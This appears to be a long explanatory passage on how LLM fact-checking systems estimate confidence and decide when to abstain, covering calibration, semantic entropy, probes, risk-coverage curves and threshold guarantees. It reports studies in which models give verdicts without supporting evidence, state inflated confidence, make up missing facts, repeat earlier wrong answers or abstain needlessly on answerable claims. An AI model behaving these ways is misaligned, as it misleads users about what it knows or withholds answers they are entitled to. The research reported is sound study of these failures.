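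Models can judge fairly well whether the material they have is sufficient to settle a question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. But when the material was insufficient, the larger models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues used a small separate model to decide when to answer, based on the main model's confidence and a rating of whether the material was sufficient. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points for Gemini, GPT and Google's smaller Gemma model. The two signals work better together because a model can be confident without evidence, and can also doubt a conclusion that the evidence supports.

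Combining evidence about several conditions into one confidence figure can hide a lack of evidence about one of them. Abdaljalil and colleagues took the difference between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction for each essential condition, and used the largest difference as the system's confidence. Suppose the question is whether a drug relieves pain in children. The evidence strongly supports "the drug relieves pain", with a difference of 0.95, but there is almost no evidence on "the patients were children", with a difference of 0.02. The system's confidence would be 0.95. It would also answer "yes", because for questions, unlike claims, it does so when the evidence supports one essential condition and contradicts none. The smallest difference would be a better guide, because the answer depends on both conditions.

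This may help to explain why all six models had higher error rates on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, when they answered only the 80% of questions with the highest confidence than when they answered everything. For GPT-4o mini, the error rate rose from 51.5% to 56%. The paper's abstract, however, reports that declining low-confidence cases substantially reduced errors. The accuracy figures for SciFact, the study's set of scientific claims, are not usable. A version of the system that never examined the evidence, and so always answered "not enough information", scored 100%, which could happen only if every claim in the test had that label.

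### Failing to find evidence and failing to use it

When a system declines to rule on a claim, it may not have been given the evidence, or it may have had the evidence and not used it. Pavlíček and colleagues told these cases apart by tracing the evidence that human annotators had relied on. They tested Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, on 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0 (a set of claims that people wrote to mislead checkers).

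In one condition, the evidence was easy to find because the system searched small stores built from the annotators' own evidence. A single search gave the judge the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still mislabeled 56 claims for which the judge had complete evidence. It answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that were supported or refuted. For 33 of these, the judge had everything the annotators had used, so more searching could not have fixed the error.

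The judge declined to rule in 15 of the 33 cases. Some of these decisions are defensible. One claim called the film *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film, and the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators counted this as refuting the claim, but a film can be both. In other cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical website. The annotators considered that enough to refute the claim, while the judge required evidence about the event itself.

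In the other 18, the judge had given a verdict and a later rule replaced it with "not enough information". One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that contradicts this and reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the label to an abstention. The rule correctly flagged the mismatch between verdict and evidence, but the judge's own notes contained the correct answer. Another rule required extra checks on claims that report someone's words. It was triggered by verbs such as "states", so it was also applied to the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states". This rule overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been right.

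The researchers then gave the same system far larger stores, including a full copy of Wikipedia with 20.8 million passages. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC loss coincided with poor retrieval, as only 6 of 99 claims had a packet containing every page the annotators had cited. On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all the loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". The system correctly declined to rule on 49 of these 65 claims with the small stores but only 14 with all of Wikipedia, and almost all the new errors were verdicts. Declining had been easy for 39 of the 65 because the small stores held nothing about the subject. When there was plenty of related text, the judge usually treated some of it as an answer.

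Some of those extra verdicts may have been justified, since the researchers didn't check whether the new passages supported them. They had also used all 293 claims while developing the system. But the comparison suggests that testing a system with no relevant text overstates how well it declines. A version that chose its own searches didn't recover the lost accuracy. Its results were not clearly better, even though it called a language model eight to eleven times per claim instead of about once.

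### Different systems, the same evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gave several systems the same packet of evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, to study judgement without retrieval. Each packet mixed the annotators' evidence on the claim with passages written for other claims. The researchers chose 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence, so a system that always answered "refuted" would score 35%.

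They compared three methods that use more computing power than a single reading by the 9B model. The first used a larger judge, such as the 27-billion-parameter version of the same model. The second had the 9B judge read the packet five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took a majority vote. The third, which they call a Tribunal, is a procedure with several roles. Two models propose quotations that bear on the claim, and ordinary code checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor model then decides what each quotation establishes, without being told what the other models cited it to show. Code turns the auditor's findings into a verdict, or abstains if none of them qualifies.

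The 9B judge labeled 186 claims correctly, the 27B judge 156, and the vote 196. The larger judge did worse than the smaller one because it answered "not enough information" more often (151 times against 93), although when it gave a verdict, it was right more often (81% against 75%). Six versions of the Tribunal, with different models in the roles, labeled only 153 to 164 claims correctly, mainly because they abstained on almost half the claims.

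In these totals, a needless abstention scores no better than a wrong verdict. The last two columns of the table below instead apply the error penalty L from the threshold rule. "Conflicting evidence" counts as a verdict in the table, as it did for the researchers.

| System | Right labels | Verdicts given | Wrong verdicts | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 50 | 103 | 3 |
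| Vote of five, 9B judge | 196 | 212 | 49 | 114 | 16 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 28 | 90 | 34 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 36 | 94 | 22 |

The vote scores best when the penalty for a wrong verdict equals the reward for a right one, but the 27B judge scores best when the penalty is three times the reward. The 27B judge overtakes the 9B judge when the penalty (L) is about 1.6 times the reward. With 300 claims and one run of each system, chance could account for part of these gaps. The 27B judge's lower accuracy doesn't show that it was worse at reading evidence.

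The two judges differed on a claim that two named men went to prison for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet contained a report that "the pair" had each received eight months for throwing bacon, but it didn't give their names. The 9B judge called this a minor gap and answered "supported", as the annotators had. The 27B judge declined to rule because nothing connected the named men to the event. This followed its instructions, which required evidence for the whole claim. The report is enough for a reader who wants to know whether the incident happened, but not for a newspaper about to print the names, so a dataset with one correct label per claim can't reflect both needs.

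Some of the Tribunal's abstentions had no such justification. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the packet contained figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The 9B and 27B judges both returned "refuted". In the version that used the 27B model in every role, the auditor also found that the figures contradicted the claim. But a rule required any period used in a numerical comparison to appear in the claim, and the claim gave no date, so this version abstained. All the other versions abstained too.

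Other results suggest caution about small differences. For 8% of the claims, reordering the passages alone changed whether the 9B system was right. The Tribunal's decisions mostly followed the tendencies of whichever model acted as auditor, so adding roles did not produce independent judgments. The models were compressed versions run on a single machine, and the researchers had developed the judge's prompt with the 9B model. Larger systems, or the same systems with other prompts, could behave differently.

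### Verdicts after the evidence is removed

The same researchers then removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. A system that relies on the passages it is given should now decline almost every time. The 9B judge still gave verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The Tribunal gave verdicts on 38 with the 9B model in every role and on 25 with the 27B model as auditor. The four setups therefore ruled on 7% to 14% of the claims.

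At least one of these verdicts came from a misreading. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing models quoted that passage against the claim, the 9B auditor accepted the quotation as evidence that the claim came from a prank site, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". The code that checks quotations did not reject this one because it was genuine. The 27B auditor correctly judged the passage irrelevant.

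But between 63% and 81% of the verdicts matched the annotators' label, whereas choosing "supported" or "refuted" at random would have matched about 35%. Some of the leftover passages may have been relevant, since the researchers had chosen ones on similar topics. The models' training data may also have influenced the verdicts. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, which could have been in that data, and telling a model to use only the packet doesn't erase what it has learned. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the researchers don't treat every such verdict as an error.

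Joren and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, when leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even though the material supplied was insufficient. Memory was part of the reason, but the models still got some questions right after the researchers excluded those they could answer with no material. A model can combine one step from a passage with another from memory. In the Acme example, a model with Alder's location in memory would need only the first two passages.

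*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on the evidence. The method replaces the names in the question and the passages with invented ones, keeps the relationships the same, and asks the model again. If the passages identify the head of a company, the model should now give the corresponding invented name. If it was recalling the real person, its answer will probably no longer match. The method repeats this with three sets of names and abstains if too few of the answers agree. On FEVER, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 62.6% to 65.5%, although one of the alternatives tested in the paper reached 66.9%.

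The test would be weaker for a plain "true" or "false", because neither answer contains a name that should change. A model that answers "false" to everything would always pass. Changing the names also wouldn't reliably expose the mistake about the prank website, which came from a shared number. And the test can penalize a model that correctly combines the passages with sound background knowledge, such as which country a town is in, because nobody has that knowledge about an invented town.

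Facts a model learned in training can still be good evidence. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label possible answers to medical questions "true", "false" or "unknown" without giving it any documents. It labelled 2.1% of the items in one dataset and 0.6% in another "unknown", and labelled 89.7% and 95.6% of the rest correctly, respectively. A system that refused to use such knowledge would withhold many correct answers. But a user can't inspect a model's memory as they can a bank statement, and it may be out of date.

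Whether a system should use what it remembers depends on what the user asks. Suppose a resident uploads a council's minutes, and the system remembers a newspaper report of a double payment. If the resident asks whether the minutes show a double payment, the report can't make the answer "yes". If the resident asks whether the council paid twice, the report is relevant, but the system should say that it is relying on memory and that the minutes don't mention the double payment.

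## How a model estimates its chance of being right

The threshold rule needs a confidence figure for each claim. Developers can get one from the probability a model assigns to its answer, a percentage it states in its response, the agreement among repeated answers, or a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. These sources can give very different figures for the same answer.

### The probability of the answer

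To choose each token (a word or word fragment), a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next and converts the logits into probabilities. If a system restricts the model's verdict on the Ashcombe claim to "true" or "false", the probability of the chosen word can serve as the model's confidence in that verdict. This requires no computation beyond producing the answer, but many commercial services don't show developers the probabilities.

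Confidence in a longer answer is harder to estimate because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among these wordings, so each can look doubtful even if the model always names the same city.

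The developer can avoid this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and comparing the logits for "True" and "False". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) computes the confidence as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False". If z is 2, the confidence is 0.88. Researchers call this measure P(True), and it takes one more short run of the model.

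Raw probabilities are often too extreme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o factual questions with four possible answers. They had to divide its logits by 4.1 to make its probabilities match its accuracy. With only two options, the same correction would turn a probability of 0.98 into about 0.72. They chose the divisor using 1,000 questions with known answers, so making this correction requires a similar set.

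### A percentage in words

The developer can also ask the model to rate how likely its answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the rating is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it can be far from both the model's accuracy and its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small models' stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities for the same questions. Some replies contained no usable number.

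*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on models' activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text). One pattern in the activations tracked how accurate the model was likely to be, and another tracked the percentage it stated. The two patterns were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. The activations therefore contained information about accuracy, but it had little influence on the stated percentage. Adjusting the second pattern to match the first made the stated percentages four to seven times better calibrated.

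### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a developer can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If seven of ten replies are "false", the confidence in "false" is 0.7. If the replies are free text, a program first has to group those that mean the same thing.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

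H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the probability that falls in group i. In a simpler version, which works without access to the model's probabilities, pᵢ is the share of the answers. If ten answers form groups of six, three and one, H is about 0.90. If all ten mean the same thing, H is 0, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. A system can decline when H is high.

The method takes about ten times as much computation as producing a single answer, plus the computation needed to compare the answers. It can also group answers incorrectly. When one model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the program treated these as different answers and reported uncertainty where there was little.

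Farquhar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier that read the model's activations. The models were from the Llama 2 generation, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

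Agreement among a model's sampled answers can also be well calibrated without special training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that in models that had only been pretrained, answers that made up 70% of the samples tended to be right about 70% of the time. The calibration broke down after reinforcement learning, and also when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Most models that people use have been through reinforcement learning, so developers can't assume that an answer given in seven of ten samples has a 70% chance of being right.

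### A classifier that reads activations

A developer who can see a model's activations can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether an answer is right. The probe takes several thousand numbers from one layer of the model, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that this calculation takes under half a millisecond once the model has processed the text. Most of the effort goes into collecting answers and labeling them right or wrong before the probe is trained.

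Elaborate probes may not be much better than simple ones. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.952, matching or beating twelve more complicated designs. They also found that hallucinated answers differed from sound ones mainly by a shift in the average activations along a single direction. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance.

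That score comes from a controlled test with paired examples, and the much lower average in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison suggests that probes do less well in ordinary use. Probes are trained on past mistakes, so they can fail on unfamiliar kinds of claims. Developers who can access a model only through a commercial service also can't use them.

### Ten answers that share a mistake

Suppose a system asks a model ten times whether people lose most of their body heat through their heads. The claim is false but appears on many web pages, and a model trained on those pages might give "true" a probability of 0.99. There would then be about a 90% chance that all ten answers were "true". Even if some replies mentioned blood flow to the scalp and others recommended wearing a hat, they would all form one group, with an agreement of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0.

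Suppose a model gives a false claim a 0.99 probability of being true. With an error penalty of L = 3, the threshold for answering is 0.75, so the system answers "true" and loses 3. Raising L to 99 raises the threshold to 0.99, which the model's estimate meets, so the system still answers. Taking 100 samples wouldn't help either, because they would only measure the model's 0.99 more precisely.

Suppose the same model gives the right verdict on a less familiar claim in seven replies out of ten. At a threshold of 0.75, the system withholds this correct verdict but gives the wrong one about body heat. No agreement threshold could allow the correct verdict and block the wrong one, because the model's replies agree more often on the wrong one.

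Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes of this kind. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. They then tested whether various confidence measures could tell right answers from self-consistent errors, and right answers from errors that varied between samples. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

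| Source of confidence | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy can fall below 0.5 here because a model making a self-consistent error gives the same wrong answer every time, while some of its right answers vary. The problem may persist as models improve. In larger models, varying errors became much rarer, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

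Tan and colleagues propose having a second model process the answer and training a probe on its activations as well (last row of the table). This works because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But two models trained on similar web pages are more likely to share a popular misconception than an obscure error, so the remedy may help least with claims like the one about body heat, for which a reliable medical source would be a better check.

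### Ranking and calibration

A confidence figure can be useful in two ways. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures, and it can give the correct probability that an answer is right, which is called calibration. **Expected calibration error** is the usual measure of calibration. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The **Brier score** is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both ranking and calibration, and lower is better.

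Suppose two systems each judge the same ten claims and get the same six right. System A always reports a confidence of 0.60. System B reports 0.99 for the six right verdicts and 0.97 for the four wrong ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Total score at L = 3, threshold 0.75 | 0 | −6 |
| Best total score with any cut-off | 0 | 6 |

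System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in models that always state their overall accuracy as their confidence. System B ranks the verdicts perfectly, but its confidence is so inflated that it answers every time and loses 6 points overall.

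A threshold needs both good ranking and good calibration. Without the first, the system can't separate the verdicts worth giving from the rest, and without the second, L/(1 + L) is the wrong place to divide them. But calibration is much easier to repair. With enough labelled claims, a developer could learn that System B's 0.97 is a bad sign and its 0.99 a good one, and convert the figures. Corrections such as dividing the logits leave the ranking unchanged, so they can't help System A. It makes sense to choose a source of confidence mainly for its ranking and then calibrate it.

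ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test the stated percentages of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that a model could hardly know the answer to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst at 0.367.

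The paper treats a score above 0.1875 as worse than random, because someone who guessed among four options and always reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, but they weren't necessarily badly calibrated. System A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, because middling probabilities produce a large squared error even when they are accurate. But a perfectly calibrated system can't average above 0.25, so Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, is poorly calibrated.

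On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to report 25% confidence, although they were right more often than that. Another group of questions was about the exact wording of books, and many of the unusable replies to those were refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers scored these refusals as random guesses at 25% confidence, so a model's Brier score partly reflects its copyright policy.

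### Signs that a question has no answer

A model's activations can carry information that a question is unanswerable even when the model goes on to answer it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* with five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They used maths problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. One problem was to find the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)], with ⊗ left undefined. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

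The models did so for only 16.9% to 54.2% of the unsolvable problems. The weakest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, made up what it needed and answered 27.8% of them. On another 55.3%, it kept reasoning until it ran out of space, often returning to the same doubt.

The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of space, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at least once. The models could also often explain what was missing, although the request for an explanation told them the problem was unanswerable.

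Probes provide evidence that doesn't depend on such hints. Liu and colleagues trained them on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes distinguished the two kinds with over 80% accuracy. Some of that accuracy might come from traces of the editing that made the problems unsolvable.

When a probe detected a likely unsolvable problem, the system inserted an instruction for the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning relied on missing information. The Llama model's rate of correct abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by about one percentage point.

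Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and declining. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions: open questions with no definite answer, reading questions whose passage might lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Before the model wrote anything, they calculated a margin by taking the highest logit for a token that could begin an answer and subtracting the highest logit for a token that could begin an abstention, such as the first part of "Unsure". A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

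This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.640 to 0.913, depending on the model and the questions. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, so the models tended to answer them anyway.

To find out why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open them all and, separately, to close them all. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted the pressure, about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

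Strengthening the components that favoured declining, by up to threefold, reduced wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstention on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models' problem was therefore not simply that they were too ready to answer. The account of two opposing groups is also incomplete. Removing the components that favoured answering should have led to more abstentions, but it switched 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way.

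Training a small classifier on the separate contributions of all these components worked better than strengthening some of them. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the classifier cut needless abstention to 12.7% and made the choice between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more accurate than using the margin alone.

These findings concern unanswerable questions, and activations may be less informative about whether an answer to an ordinary question is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues shifted the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B toward those it had when its confidence was high or low. The model declined 7.0% of questions at the strongest high-confidence setting and 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence one, so its internal confidence does affect whether it declines. But a probe on its activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so a model that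 declines when its confidence is low can still decline questions it would have answered correctly and answer others incorrectly.

### How wording changes abstention

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues asked models factual questions that all had answers. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of them, but only 29% when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

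A model may not apply an exact confidence threshold even when told to. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a stated figure. They estimate that it declined half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%. Under the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B hardly ever declined until the threshold reached 80%, but with a paraphrased prompt it declined every question at a threshold of 100%. Developers who need a precise threshold should use ordinary code, not the model, to compare it with a calibrated confidence figure.

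Earlier turns in a conversation also affect how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers from four open models that had been given no evidence. They then asked the same questions again with passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer, so declining was usually the right response. In some conversations, the model's own wrong answer appeared as an earlier reply ("The answer is c."). In others, the user insisted on it ("I'm certain the answer is c. Please confirm it."). The table shows the change in abstention rate, in percentage points, compared with conversations that didn't mention the wrong answer.

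| Model | After a confident earlier reply | When the user insisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.7 | +21.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The passages were the same in every version of a question, so the evidence can't explain these differences. Gemma declined 383 questions when the conversation didn't mention the wrong answer. After the confident reply, it repeated the wrong answer to 160 of them and gave a different wrong answer to 31. Nemotron's figures barely changed because it almost never declined under any condition.

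The results for insistent users are harder to interpret. Pagadala and colleagues caution that this version changed both the speaker and the wording, and added a request for confirmation. Saying it couldn't confirm the answer counted as abstaining for a model, so the rise in abstentions for gpt-oss may reflect the request as much as the user's pressure. The abstention figures come from an exploratory analysis with one response per condition.

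Another comparison in the study isolates the effect of wording better, because the speaker stays the same. Gemma repeated the wrong answer 50.0% of the time when its earlier reply was "The answer is c", and 30.9% of the time when that reply was "My best guess is c, but I'm not sure".

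## The trade-off between errors and answers withheld

A developer who has a confidence figure for every claim can choose how often the system gives a verdict by setting the minimum confidence required. Raising this threshold usually prevents some wrong verdicts, but it also withholds some that would have been right. **Coverage** is the share of claims that get a verdict, and **selective risk** is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studied how selective risk changes with coverage. Researchers plot this relationship as a **risk-coverage curve**.

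### Drawing the curve

In this example, a system reaches a provisional verdict on each of ten claims, and a person with better evidence then marks each verdict right or wrong. The developer sorts the verdicts from most to least confident and finds that those at ranks 5, 8, 9 and 10 are wrong. Giving only the top verdict produces the first point on the curve, giving the top two produces the second, and so on. The first four points all have a selective risk of 0, so the table starts at the fourth. The last two columns show the total score at two error penalties.

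| Verdicts given | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 33% | 3 | −3 |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 2 | −6 |

The system should give seven verdicts when the penalty L is 1, but only four when it is 3.

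The curve isn't smooth. Selective risk jumps to 20% with the fifth verdict, then falls to 14% because the next two are right. With thousands of claims the jumps are smaller, but the curve can still have bumps if errors cluster at high confidence, as they do when a model has learned a popular misconception. Raising the threshold can then increase the error rate among the remaining verdicts. Ties in confidence also limit the choice of coverage. If a model assigns 90% confidence to half of all claims, no threshold can separate those claims.

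A perfect ranking would put all four errors last, so selective risk would stay at 0 up to 60% coverage. The risk would still reach 40% at full coverage, because reordering the verdicts doesn't correct any of them. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its curve. To get a better curve, the developer has to improve either the ranking or the verdicts.

Terven and colleagues improved the curve for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. They trained a selector, an add-on that decides which answers to release, on 8,000 of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong. They then compared the selector with the model's own P(True), after calibrating both. On trivia questions, across two thresholds, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the gain came from judging those answers better.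 But on a second set of questions, the selector scored worse than a system that always declined.

Their scoring formula also shows when a system does better than silence. Rewritten with the error penalty L, the average score per claim is

coverage × (1 − (1 + L) × selective risk).

This is above 0 only if selective risk is below 1/(1 + L), which is 25% when L is 3. But a system can stay below that limit and still give verdicts it should withhold. In the table, seven verdicts have a selective risk of 14%, yet at L = 3 they score less than the first four alone.

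Selective risk is an average over all the verdicts given, while the confidence threshold applies to each verdict separately. If a system's confidence is well calibrated and spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, a threshold of 0.9 produces a selective risk of about 5%. A developer willing to accept errors in 5% of verdicts who set the threshold at 0.95 would withhold half of those verdicts unnecessarily.

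### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers often compare systems by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. For ten claims, this is the average of the ten selective risks. It is 0.149 in the example, while a random ranking of the same verdicts would average 0.40.

AURC gives great weight to errors at the top of the ranking. A second system gets nine of ten claims right, but its one mistake is on the claim it is most confident about. Its selective risk is 100% at the first point, 50% at the second, 33% at the third, and so on, which gives an area of 0.293. By this measure it looks about twice as bad as the first system, which made four mistakes.

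Two variants try to correct the measure. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2019) subtracts the area that a perfect ranking of the same verdicts would have, which leaves the excess area, or E-AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the number of wrong verdicts by the total number of claims, including those the system declined. The area under this new curve is called AUGRC.

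| Measure | First system (four errors) | Second system (one error, ranked first) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 60% | 90% |
| AURC | 0.149 | 0.293 |
| E-AURC | 0.037 | 0.283 |
| AUGRC | 0.120 | 0.100 |

E-AURC measures the quality of the ranking but doesn't show how often the system is right. A system that got every claim wrong would have an excess area of 0, because no other ranking could do better. AUGRC gives the second system a slightly better score, since an early error no longer counts as a selective risk of 100%. Traub and colleagues found that using AUGRC changed the order of competing confidence methods on five of six datasets.

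All three measures average over levels of coverage that a given user might never want. At L = 3, the second system scores 6 by answering everything, while the first can't score above 4. At L = 9, the second system can't score above 0, and the first still scores 4 by giving its top four verdicts. A developer who knows the penalty should therefore compare the scores directly. The areas are more useful when researchers are developing a confidence measure and don't know who will use it.

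### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The first system made no errors in its top four verdicts, but that is weak evidence that it is safe at 40% coverage. A system that was wrong half the time would still get four in a row right about 6% of the time. A developer who wants to promise a low selective risk needs to test the threshold on a larger set of claims that were not used to build the system.

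To be 95% sure that selective risk (the error rate among verdicts given) is below 5%, a developer who has fixed the threshold in advance needs 59 verdicts on held-out claims with no errors. If one verdict is wrong, the developer needs 93, and if two are wrong, 124. A system with 20% coverage gives verdicts on only a fifth of claims, so it needs about 295 held-out claims to produce 59 verdicts.

Developers usually want to try several thresholds and keep the best, which raises the chance that one passes by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that accounts for this. For each threshold, the method counts the errors on the held-out cases and calculates an upper limit for the true selective risk. If the limit is too high, it tries a stricter threshold next, and otherwise a looser one, halving the range each time. It divides the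 permitted chance of failure among the attempts. With 1,000 held-out cases there are ten attempts, and the number of error-free verdicts needed in the example rises from 59 to 104.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted the classifier as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses. The classifier answered for almost 60% of the images, and they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that its error rate on those images was at most 2%.

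The guarantee applies to the error rate across all verdicts, so the rate for a group of similar claims can be much higher. It also doesn't ensure any particular coverage. If the confidence figures rank verdicts poorly, the only threshold that passes may withhold nearly every verdict. The guarantee assumes that new claims resemble the held-out ones, as random draws from the same source would.

Conformal methods rely on a similar assumption. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that suits this problem. With 199 held-out claims and a limit of 5%, the developer picks the lowest threshold at which the system gives at most nine wrong verdicts, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 0.05. The extra 1 allows for the system getting the next claim wrong. The limit holds on average over the held-out sets the developer might have drawn, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's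 holds for all but a small share of them.

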